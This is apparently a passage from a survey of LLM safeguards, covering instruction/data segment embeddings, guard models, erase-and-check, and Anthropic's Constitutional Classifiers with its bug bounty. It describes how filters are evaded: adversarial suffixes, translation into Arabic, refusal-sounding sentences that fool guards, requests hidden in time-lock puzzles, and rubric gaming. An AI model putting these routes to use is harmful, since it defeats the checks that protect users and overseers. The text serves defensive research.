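One of the best results is partly an artefact of the scoring. The ISE model trained on ordinary conversations resisted 97.5% of attempts to extract its system message, while the one trained against such attempts resisted 91.9%. Wu and colleagues explain that the model trained on ordinary conversations was worse at following instructions in general. It sometimes responded to an attack by reciting only part of its system message, which the test did not count as a successful extraction.

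Another test for false refusals used 691 harmless prompts from real users. ISE raised the share the model answered by about 10% after training on ordinary conversations, but lowered it slightly after training on the other two collections.

### ASIDE, which rotates the data

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks the source of a token by rotating its embedding. Instructions keep their ordinary embeddings. For data, the model splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). In the example above, "messages" would stay at (0.6, 0.2) in an instruction and become (−0.2, 0.6) in a tool result. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, but the model still needs fine-tuning to use it.

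Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions that included no attacks. To measure how well the models separate instructions from data, they inserted an unrelated instruction into one or the other. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction when it appears among the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. Models with ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 points higher than models with delimiters and were about as useful in most cases. On a test of injections hidden in text, ASIDE cut the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9%.

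ISE showed no consistent improvement over delimiters in these tests, which is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' findings. Both teams fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on a version of Alpaca without attacks and tested it on similar injections. ISE cut the attack success rate from 49.4% with delimiters to about 34% in Wu and colleagues' experiment, but only from 45.3% to 44.2% in Zverev and colleagues' experiment. The training answers and other settings differed, so the benefit of ISE may depend heavily on how developers fine-tune the model.

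Zverev and colleagues also found a possible reason for the weak result. A probe on the ISE version of Llama 3.1 8B separated instructions from data perfectly in the first layer, but in later layers its accuracy fell to about that of a model with delimiters. The ASIDE model kept the distinction better. When the researchers gave a planted instruction its unrotated embedding, the ASIDE model obeyed it almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation itself was protecting it.

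Another way to keep the mark from fading is to repeat it in every layer. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) gives each layer its own table of source vectors, which adds about 0.4 million parameters (0.005%) to Llama 3.1 8B. Gradient-based attacks succeeded 1.6 to 9.2 times less often against models marked this way than against models with a mark only at the input.

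### Larger models and adaptive attackers

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of ASIDE in *Heads of Security*. They added it to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, and tried several ways of training it. The best version obeyed 8.7% of instructions planted in data, compared with 71.3% for the original model, but it had almost lost the ability to use tools. It completed 9 of 95 ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, while the original completed about 60. In one failure, the model wrote that it was fetching a to-do list but never called the tool. No injection succeeded against it on AgentDojo, but this is weak evidence that it is secure, because it could barely carry out any actions.

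Shilov and colleagues suspect that this kind of damage comes from retraining a whole model on a narrow set of single-turn examples. Their design leaves the original weights unchanged and acts on attention, the operation by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. Each layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel, and the design learns how much to scale each head's attention to trusted and untrusted text. It added only 18,432 parameters to GPT-OSS-20B.

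The test used an attacker model that learned by trial and error from the target's responses. The table shows the highest success rate that any version of the attacker achieved.

| Model | No added defence | SecAlign | Attention scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

None of the injections in the static version of the test worked on GPT-OSS-20B, even without an added defence. An attacker with access to the weights could still break the new design, but needed roughly three times as much computation to succeed half the time. The protection also lowered the Llama model's success at ordinary tasks on one of four agent benchmarks, from 33.7% to 18.3%. In a separate test, the protected GPT-OSS-20B ignored the planted instructions but warned the user about only 3.1% of injections, down from 11.0%.

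In *Semantic Overlays*, Penman (2026) also kept the original model frozen and trained small add-on networks that adjust the activations of untrusted text at every layer but the first. On Qwen3.5 9B, this raised the separation score from 24.3% to 98.8%. Adding just one learned vector per layer to the untrusted text reached 98.4%, but let through about twice as many attacks from one human-written set as the networks did. Plain vectors can therefore produce most of the gain in separation if they are added at many layers. Against a gradient-based attacker, Penman's defence failed on 72% of 50 test items, which fell to 14% after a short round of adversarial training.

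The closest successor to ISE is a design by Zhang, Huang and Gu (*Origin Is All You Need*, 2026) for models of up to 8 billion parameters. They kept a learned vector for each source but argue that labelling tokens is not enough, because the network rescales its inputs and can dilute the added signal. Their model also learns how strongly to apply the vector, and a further term reduces its attention to untrusted text while it writes its answer. They report attack success rates near zero, including on kinds of injection absent from the training data, and resistance to attackers who had the weights.

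### What a correct label leaves open

Even a model that never confuses data with instructions can be misled by the data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false information can corrupt an agent's actions, for example through the values it passes to a tool. If a user asks an assistant to pay an invoice and a fraudster has changed the account number, the assistant can treat the invoice purely as data and still send the money to the wrong account. A model cannot shut such text out completely, because the content has to affect its output when it summarises a page or pays a bill.

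Shilov and colleagues note that some tasks, such as installing a software package, also require the model to follow instructions from outside sources. The application has to decide which sources to trust, and a segment embedding only passes that decision to the model.

The gap is wider for harmful requests that users type themselves. ISE marks such a request as the user's, but, as with the instruction hierarchy, the source is grounds for refusal only if a higher-ranked instruction forbids the request. Zhang and colleagues report that their design also helps against jailbreaks, but that design treats the user's text as permitted by default, so the label alone cannot explain a refusal.

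Wu and colleagues measured this case separately. They left harmful requests out of the training data and then tested with such requests combined with published jailbreak prompts. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B, trained on ordinary conversations, gave a safe response.

| Type of request | Without ISE | With ISE |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 26.0% | 44.0% |
| Hate and harassment | 24.0% | 26.0% |
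| Illegal goods and services | 28.0% | 34.0% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.5% | 39.0% |
| Sexual content | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Violence | 22.2% | 29.6% |

ISE helped in every category, but more than half of the jailbreaks in each still worked. When the training data included the more varied system messages, ISE made little or no difference to resistance to harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised resistance to these requests by around 5%, compared with more than 10% for every other kind of attack. It is not obvious why a source label should help here. Wu and colleagues say that ISE offers limited protection against adaptive jailbreaks and suggest combining it with adversarial training.

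## Llama Guard and other separate filter models

A guard model is used only to check whether the content of a request is dangerous. A segment embedding can't show this because it just marks who wrote the request. Most current guards follow a pattern Meta set with Llama Guard in December 2023.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gave several reasons why existing moderation services were a poor fit for chatbots. None of these services distinguished between users, who mostly ask for information, and assistants, which mostly supply it. Each enforced a fixed policy, and customers could not retrain the small models behind them. Meta's researchers instead fine-tuned an ordinary language model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, to apply a written policy to a conversation.

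### From a list of hazards to a score

Llama Guard's input is a text in four parts:

1. The guidelines, a numbered list of hazards with a description of what each one covers. Meta's list had six: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.
2. The task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's.
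3. The conversation, which can have one turn or many.
4. The output format. The first line must be "safe" or "unsafe", and an "unsafe" verdict needs a second line with the codes of the violated categories.

In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct verdict on the question is "safe", and the correct verdict on the reply is "unsafe" followed by the code for criminal planning.

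The operator can also read a number behind the verdict. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for Llama Guard, so the probability of "unsafe" in first place can serve as a score:

*s* = P(first token is "unsafe", given the guidelines, task and conversation)

The operator picks a threshold *τ* and blocks the message if its score *s* is at least *τ*. If the guidelines list only one hazard, the score applies to that hazard alone, so an operator could set a stricter threshold for weapons than for sexual content.

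The policy is a list of categories in the model's input, so an operator can change it by editing text, but this works only if the model uses the list. Inan and colleagues altered their training examples to teach the model to do so. In some examples they deleted categories that the conversation did not violate. In others they deleted every category it did violate and changed the correct verdict to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. The dataset was small, with 13,997 pairs of prompts and answers, a quarter of them kept for testing. Only 89 of the prompts concerned self-harm.

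The researchers measured the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe messages that the filter flags. The area summarizes the trade-off between them across all thresholds, and a perfect filter scores 1.

| Filter | Meta's prompts | Meta's answers | OpenAI's moderation test | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
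| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API (Google) | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

The first two columns favour Llama Guard, because Meta labelled the test examples under the same policy as the training examples. The other two are a fairer test. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, every filter did much worse. On OpenAI's test, adding two to four examples per category to the guidelines raised Llama Guard's score to 0.872, above that of OpenAI's own service.

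Inan and colleagues warned that Llama Guard was trained almost entirely on English text and might lack the knowledge to classify some cases. It is also a language model that takes the attacker's text as input, so a prompt injection might change its classification.

### What newer guards add

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) added a third task, detecting whether an answer is a refusal. This helps identify false refusals, which a harm label can't distinguish from helpful answers. For example, if a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, a helpful answer and a refusal are both harmless.

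WildGuard also addressed a weakness in earlier open guards, which did reasonably well on plainly worded prompts but did poorly on jailbreaks. Rao and colleagues collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations and applied them to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that the guard would not learn to treat an odd style as proof of harm. They then had several language models write a refusal and a compliant answer to each of thousands of prompts. The training set had about 87,000 examples. Used as a filter, WildGuard cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%, and they report that it did so without refusing too many harmless requests.

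People often disagree about which answers are harmful. Three annotators judged each item in WildGuard's test set, and their agreement on whether an answer was harmful was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of a guard's apparent errors are therefore cases where people disagree about the correct label.

Qwen3Guard, from the Qwen team at Alibaba, can label content "controversial", meaning that its safety depends on the context or the policy. The operator chooses a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team had few examples of controversial content, so it split its training data in half and trained a strict and a lenient guard on each half. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked cases as controversial when the two guards disagreed.

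The Qwen team compared its guard with several others, including Google's ShieldGemma, Nvidia's NemoGuard and the multilingual PolyGuard. The table gives F1 scores (maximum 100), which combine precision and recall at a single threshold.

| Guard | English prompts | English answers | Answers from reasoning models | Prompts in 40 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 79.4 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 46.6 |
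| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 75.9 | 67.5 | 59.3 | 41.7 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 70.0 | 65.9 | 68.0 | 61.4 |
| NemoGuard (8B) | 82.9 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 42.7 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 87.0 | 74.0 | 81.1 | 80.9 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 85.8 | 79.9 | 71.4 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 90.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 85.0 |

Llama Guard 4 scored lower than its predecessor in every column. Qwen3Guard leads on English prompts partly because its average uses whichever mode did better on each test set. Either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below PolyGuard. Its lead on English answers depends less on this scoring, since strict mode alone averages 83.6.

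The two modes' scores also show how much the test sets differ in what they count as harmful. Strict mode scored 91.4 on Aegis, which has a strict policy, but 68.8 on OpenAI's test set. Loose mode scored 76.0 on Aegis and 81.3 on OpenAI's. The Qwen team suggests that some test sets count a borderline prompt as safe because the main model may still answer it safely, while others count it as harmful because the filter should stop it first.

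Llama Guard and WildGuard judge a finished answer, which the user may already have read. A streaming version of Qwen3Guard labels each token as it arrives, using small classifiers attached to the guard's last layer, and flags the answer when two tokens in a row look unsafe. It scored about two points lower than the non-streaming version. In almost 86% of 813 answers, its first flag fell in the sentence where human annotators had marked the start of the problem. When the text included the model's written reasoning, the guard caught the problem within 128 tokens about 67% of the time. Qwen3Guard's classifiers read the guard's own activations, whereas some later filters read those of the main model.

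Developers can also use a guard to train the main model. When the Qwen team rewarded a small model only for answers that the guard classified as safe, its refusal rate on a mostly harmful set of prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. A reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals brought the rate down to 5.3%. WildGuard rated 98.1% of the resulting model's answers safe, but a large general-purpose model rated 86.5% safe, so the size of the improvement depends on which model rates the answers.

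*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) points out that a detector can rank attacks above harmless prompts on average and still score many attacks below the threshold that an operator needs to keep false refusals rare. The paper compares several kinds of injection detector on data that resembled their training data and data that did not. Detectors built on neural language models did best overall, but no detector was best everywhere, and a simple one based on word patterns remained competitive on a particularly hard set.

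### Harmful answers that sound like refusals

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found a flaw that ordinary test scores do not reveal. They added one short sentence that sounded like a refusal to answers that people had labelled harmful, leaving the harmful content unchanged. In many cases the guard changed its verdict from harmful to harmless.

They tested nine guards from six families with three such sentences. An answer counts as a failure if the guard flagged the original and at least one of the sentences made it pass. If *D* is the set of harmful answers, and *I*ₚ(*x*) is 1 when sentence *p* reverses the correct verdict on answer *x* and 0 otherwise, the failure rate is

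(1 / |*D*|) × Σ maxₚ *I*ₚ(*x*)

where the sum runs over all the answers in *D*. Answers that the guard missed from the start stay in the denominator, so the failure rate cannot exceed the guard's detection rate. As a control, Feng and colleagues inserted three sentences that expressed no refusal. The table gives results for 282 harmful answers from WildGuard's test set, with the sentence at the beginning. GuardReasoner is a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict.

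| Guard | Caught unaltered | Lost to refusal wording | Lost to neutral wording | Lost to refusal wording after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
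| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% | not repaired |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% | not repaired |

Even without the added sentences, the guards missed between 19% and 38% of the harmful answers. With the sentences added, WildGuard missed more than half of those it had caught before. On a second test set, Aegis2, WildGuard's failure rate was 54.8% with the sentence at the beginning and 59.4% with it at the end. Within a family, the smaller guard was usually more vulnerable. For the larger Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard models, the refusal wording did only slightly more damage than neutral text in this test.

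Feng and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. WildGuard's set contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, and half of them (10,651) are refusals, all labelled "harmless". In GuardReasoner's set, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". Because of this labelling, the matched pairs of refusals and compliant answers that helped WildGuard recognise refusals also let it judge harm by checking for a refusal. The two Nemotron guards barely reacted to the refusal wording. Their training data included 5,200 additional safe answers, many of which explained the danger or offered other help instead of simply declining.

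This explanation is plausible but not proven. The guards differ in more than their training data, the data for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard is unpublished, and no guard was retrained on corrected data to see whether the flaw disappeared. A further experiment by Feng and colleagues supports the explanation. They built up two of the sentences piece by piece, and WildGuard's failure rate rose as the wording expressed a refusal more completely, from 4.6% to 21.4% for one sentence and from 7.1% to 37.7% for the other.

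They repaired the guard by permanently disabling the attention heads and neurons that produced the mistake. To find these components, they froze the guard's weights and learned an on–off switch for each head and neuron, using up to 300 examples that fooled the guard and 150 ordinary ones. They trained the switches so that the guard would behave normally in one setting and reproduce the mistake when every switch was reversed. The disabled components made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total.

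The repair cut the seven guards' average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4% and barely changed their F1 score on unaltered answers. It also worked on most guards when the sentence came in the middle or at the end, although the training examples had it only at the beginning. GuardReasoner remained the weakest. The test was static and used the same three sentences that the researchers had used to find the faulty components. Before the repair, trying six sentences instead of three had raised the smaller GuardReasoner's failure rate from 21.7% to 28.1%, so an attacker who searched for new wordings would probably fool the repaired guards more often than this test did.

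### Erase-and-check, a filter with a guarantee

Developers can repair a flaw like this only after someone finds it. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) sought a guarantee against every attack of a certain kind, including those not yet invented. They began with attacks that add a string of tokens to the end of an otherwise unchanged harmful request. Automated versions with suffixes of only 20 tokens had succeeded up to 84% of the time against closed models such as GPT-3.5.

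Their method, erase-and-check, can use any filter that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. To cover suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it works as follows:

1. Check the full prompt.
2. Remove the last token and check what is left.
3. Continue removing one token at a time until 20 are gone, checking each version.
4. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of the 21 versions.

Suppose a harmful request is 12 tokens long and an attacker appends 8 more. The suffix may fool the filter when it checks the full prompt, and what remains of the suffix may still fool it after up to seven deletions. But after eight deletions only the original request is left, so erase-and-check must block the attack if the filter would flag that request on its own.

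Let *h*(*P*) be 1 if the filter flags prompt *P* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *E*(*P*) be the same for erase-and-check. For any suffix *α* of at most 20 tokens,

*E*(*P* + *α*) ≥ *h*(*P*)

This holds for every harmful request, so it also holds for the average over a set of them. The average of *h* is the filter's detection rate on clean prompts, and the method's detection rate under attack cannot be lower than that. A developer can therefore measure the guarantee without running any attacks.

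Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. Llama 2, prompted to act as a classifier, detected 92% of 520 clean harmful requests, so the guarantee is 92%. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned for the task, detected all 120 of its test requests, but with so few requests its true miss rate could still be about 2%.

The guarantee matters because a filter that scores well on clean prompts can still fail under attack. When the DistilBERT filter checked only the full prompt, an automated attack that added 12 tokens cut its detection rate from 100% to zero.

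The cost falls mainly on harmless prompts. The procedure can stop as soon as the filter flags something, but a harmless prompt has to pass all 21 checks, and each is another chance of a false refusal. If the filter wrongly flagged each version with an independent probability *f*, the chance of a false refusal would be

1 − (1 − *f*)²¹

which is 2.1% for *f* = 0.1% and 19% for *f* = 1%. The real increase should be smaller, because the versions are nearly identical and the filter tends to make the same decision about all of them. In tests, the Llama 2 version passed at least 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%. Kumar and colleagues had trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts to keep this rate high. Even so, a false-refusal rate of 2% would block about 200,000 requests in the earlier example of a service with 10 million.

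Covering more kinds of attack makes the method much slower. If the added text can be anywhere in the prompt, the filter has to delete each stretch of up to 20 tokens in turn and check what remains, which takes about 1,000 checks for a 50-token prompt. If the added tokens can be scattered, it has to try every combination. With DistilBERT, covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions that offer no guarantee. One checked a random 30% of the shortened prompts and caught more than 90% of automated suffix attacks, taking less than 0.03 seconds per prompt.

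The guarantee applies only if the prompt still contains the original request word for word. It does not cover attacks that paraphrase the request, hide it in a story or add more than 20 tokens. It also does not cover requests that the filter misses even in their plain form, as Llama 2 did with 8% of them.

### A limit on filters weaker than the model

No filter can offer a guarantee against all prompts and for all models, according to Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main theorem rests on three assumptions:

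- The filter runs much faster than the model it guards. Its developer can test the model by sending it prompts, but the filter cannot see the model's weights or internal workings.
- Harmless prompts are highly varied, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are coded messages that take little time to create but a long series of steps to open, and using more computers in parallel does not help.

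The best-known puzzle requires squaring a number *r* over and over, *t* times, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*:

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

Here *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut to the answer. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that the main model has time to solve and the filter does not. The locked request looks like a random string of bits. Language models use random numbers to choose their words, so the attacker can replace those numbers with this string to generate a prompt that reads like any harmless one. The main model, which Ball and colleagues design for the purpose, recovers the string, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. On almost all ordinary prompts it behaves exactly like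 a normal model.

The filter cannot reliably tell the attacker's prompts from harmless ones, so its detection rate for these attacks cannot be noticeably higher than its false-refusal rate. It could stop most of these attacks only by refusing most legitimate users.

The theorem proves that such a model can exist, but not that any model in use resembles it. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model's behaviour is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have caused real damage before. In 2016, attackers stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed purely theoretical. This is a reason for caution, but developers still have to test how well a filter protects a particular model.

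Attackers may not need cryptography to exploit a gap in ability between the filter and the main model. In the Qwen team's tests, WildGuard scored 93.9 on harmful prompts in English but 17.3 on the same test in Arabic. If the main model handles Arabic well, translating a harmful prompt into Arabic may be enough to get it past the filter.

Further theorems cover filters with more computing power. They require weaker cryptographic assumptions than the main theorem, but they apply only if the model cooperates with the attacker, which Ball and colleagues acknowledge may be uncommon today. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the model has a public key that the attacker can use, no practical prompt filter can detect the hidden requests, even one that runs longer than the model.

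Ball and colleagues' result on output filters also applies to filters more powerful than the model, but it assumes that the harm is not apparent from the text, as with a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise, so the result is a weaker objection to checking answers for the more obvious hazards on Llama Guard's list, such as weapon instructions.

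Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe on their own. This does not contradict the guarantee of erase-and-check, which covers only prompts that contain the harmful request in plain form. It also does not rule out a guard as capable as the main model, such as the second copy that Guo and colleagues used to check responses. Ball and colleagues object that such a guard would also need to be made safe, and that a safe guard would leave little reason to use the untrusted model. This objection is weaker when the guard only has to give a verdict and its developer has trained it for that task, as Anthropic did with filters based on a written constitution. Ball and colleagues' main theorem also assumes that the filter cannot access the main model's activations, so it does not apply to filters that read them.

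## Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters, like Llama Guard, are language models fine-tuned to label text, but they cover a much narrower range of harm. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop people without specialist training from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They reasoned that such a person would need detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions and could not easily spot a wrong one. A jailbreak that worked on a single question would be little help, so they focused on universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions.

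Anthropic's first system has an input classifier and an output classifier, which checks the answer while the main model writes it. Anthropic trained both using a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

### From written rules to training data

The published example constitution covers chemical weapons. The forbidden part covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on their sale. The permitted part is much longer and includes school chemistry, common medicines and household products. It also includes other crimes, such as phishing scams, because this filter is meant to catch only chemical weapons and leaves the rest to Claude's refusal training.

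The researchers turn these lists into training data as follows:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, writes queries for every category in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. The researchers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system message and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
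4. They add a pool of ordinary prompts and answers, so that the filters also see plenty of legitimate use.

Adding examples generated from the permitted categories to the training data made the classifiers more than 40% more robust, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless requests can use a stricter threshold without blocking too many of them.

To change the rules, Anthropic edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the filters. This doesn't change Claude or require anyone to collect and label real conversations about weapons. Llama Guard is quicker to change because it takes its policy as part of its input, but Anthropic's method can train the filters on thousands of examples of where a new boundary lies.

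Anthropic first deployed the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when they covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The constitution for that deployment had a third category, for uses that were relevant to biological weapons but might be legitimate. Anthropic can also respond to a newly discovered jailbreak by having a model write many variations on it and training the classifier to block them. It aims to do this within days or weeks. The retraining helps most against attacks that resemble the original jailbreak.

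Anthropic has not released the classifiers' weights, but other developers can use the same method. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open input filter trained from 46 written policies with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, its developers generated harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose. The smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter version had a higher average F1 score (90.9) on seven test sets than any other open guard in the comparison, including one with 27 billion parameters. These were static tests of prompts alone, so they support the data-generation method but do not show whether the filter would resist a universal jailbreak.

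### Reading the prompt and the answer

The input classifier works much like Llama Guard, using the model's next word as the verdict. Sharma and colleagues also trained it to block any prompt that tries to set up a code or disguise the answer, whatever the hidden content. They needed this rule because the output classifier does not receive the prompt, so it could miss a harmful answer written in code.

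The rule also partly remedies the gap in ability that Ball and colleagues identified. A filter that cannot decode a message can still reject it for being in code. But it has to detect the code first, and the hidden requests in Ball and colleagues' proof look like ordinary text.

The output classifier has an extra layer that gives a score after every token. If the threshold is 0.7 and the scores for the first four tokens would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, the system stops the answer at the third token, even though the next score would have been lower. In practice, the highest score so far determines whether the system stops the answer.

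In training, each complete answer has a label *y*, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The classifier has to predict that label from every partial version of the answer, which teaches it to recognise early where an answer is heading. If *p*ₜ is its estimate after *t* tokens, training minimises

*λL*ₙ + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ)

BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. *L*ₙ is the usual penalty for mispredicting the next token, and *λ* sets its weight. Sharma and colleagues include *L*ₙ to regularise training.

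The estimate *p*ₜ could be the latest score, *s*ₜ, or the highest score so far. The highest score matches how the filter works in use, but then only one token in each answer affects the training, which can make it unstable. The researchers therefore moved gradually from one to the other:

*p*ₜ = (1 − *ω*)*s*ₜ + *ω* max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

where *ω* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. A next-word verdict, as in the input classifier, was slightly more accurate for outputs too, but the scoring layer made it simpler to check an answer as it appeared.

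A streaming filter can also stop an answer too late. To measure this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts and cut each one off where the output classifier would have stopped it. A judge model rated 117 of the shortened answers, or about 1.2% of all attempts, as still harmful.

### Grading an attack

Sharma and colleagues compared answers with those of an unguarded model rather than counting every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak. A jailbroken model may give a vague or useless answer, so that count would exaggerate the danger.

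For each target question, a helpful-only model writes five answers. A language model lists the important details in them, grouped by topic, and combines the lists into a rubric. *α* is the average number of topics the unguarded answers cover. To grade an attack, a language model puts any disguised text into plain English, then counts how many of the topics the answer covers.

The two tests used different thresholds for counting an answer as harmful. In the bug bounty, an answer had to cover at least *α*/2 topics, rounded up. In the automated test, it had to cover at least *α*/4 topics, rounded up, with a minimum of two, and a language model also had to agree that it addressed the question. If unguarded answers covered ten topics on average, an attacker would need five in the bounty but only three in the automated test. The success rates from the two tests are therefore not directly comparable.

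A rubric of this kind gives an answer credit for mentioning the right things, even if nobody could follow the answer, and participants in the bounty soon exploited this.

### The bug bounty on the prototype

Anthropic ran the bounty with HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part over two months. Anthropic gave them ten questions about CBRN weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme Anthropic told them which of their answers had passed and let them try again once.

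Nobody won the full prize. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. When the answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report contained more than five, and the most successful participant had six across all their reports.

The result depends partly on the definition of "universal". Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions in half the detail, and they would have counted as universal jailbreaks if the definition had required only a majority. Sharma and colleagues argue that most high-scoring reports exploited the rubric. Participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or asked for very long answers that touched on many topics by chance. One answer covered 8 of 12 topics without mentioning the dangerous substance. Familiar universal jailbreaks that keep the harmful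 purpose explicit did not appear among the successful attacks.

The often-quoted figure of 3,000 hours comes from the low end of an estimate. From usage logs and participants' own reports of their time, Sharma and colleagues estimated an average total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. The average works out to about 26 hours per active participant.

One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but a fault in the surrounding software let it continue sending up to 128 tokens after an answer was flagged.

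The prototype's main defect was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher who took part in the bounty, said it often refused basic questions about biology and chemistry (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*, 2025, republished from MIT Technology Review). A filter that blocks nearly half of all traffic should be hard to get past, so the bounty is weak evidence about any version a company could sell.

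### A usable version and the automated test

Anthropic then rebuilt the classifiers with a longer list of permitted content, more data, more kinds of variation, new thresholds and a smaller model. It trained one new version on the bounty's subject and another on chemical weapons alone.

| Version | Subject | Filter built from | Refusals on Claude.ai | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN weapons | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 44% of traffic | Bug bounty |
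| Improved | CBRN weapons | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 1.74% of traffic | Replay of prompts from the bounty |
| Improved | Chemical weapons | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 points more than without filters | Automated attacks |

The replay used a random tenth of the prompts that participants sent during the bounty. Claude without classifiers gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. The prototype's input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding its output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The improved CBRN version did even better, but the comparison favours it because participants designed their prompts to beat the prototype.

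For the automated test, the researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts from ten questions about chemical weapons. They combined published techniques with attacks found inside Anthropic, and discarded prompts that failed even on a helpful-only model. The classifiers cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). No single technique worked on all ten questions.

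The prompts included 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, and the system blocked over 95% of them. This is good evidence that the filters had learned more than a list of known attacks. But the attacks were static, and the researchers had chosen the thresholds that caught the most attempts in their own collection of jailbreaks while keeping false refusals within set limits. Both choices may have made the block rate higher than it would be against an adaptive attacker.

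The classifiers also did better than a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model prompted to act as a filter, although they used a smaller model. In further experiments, robustness improved with larger classifiers and more training data.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, all of whom passed the first level, and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges.

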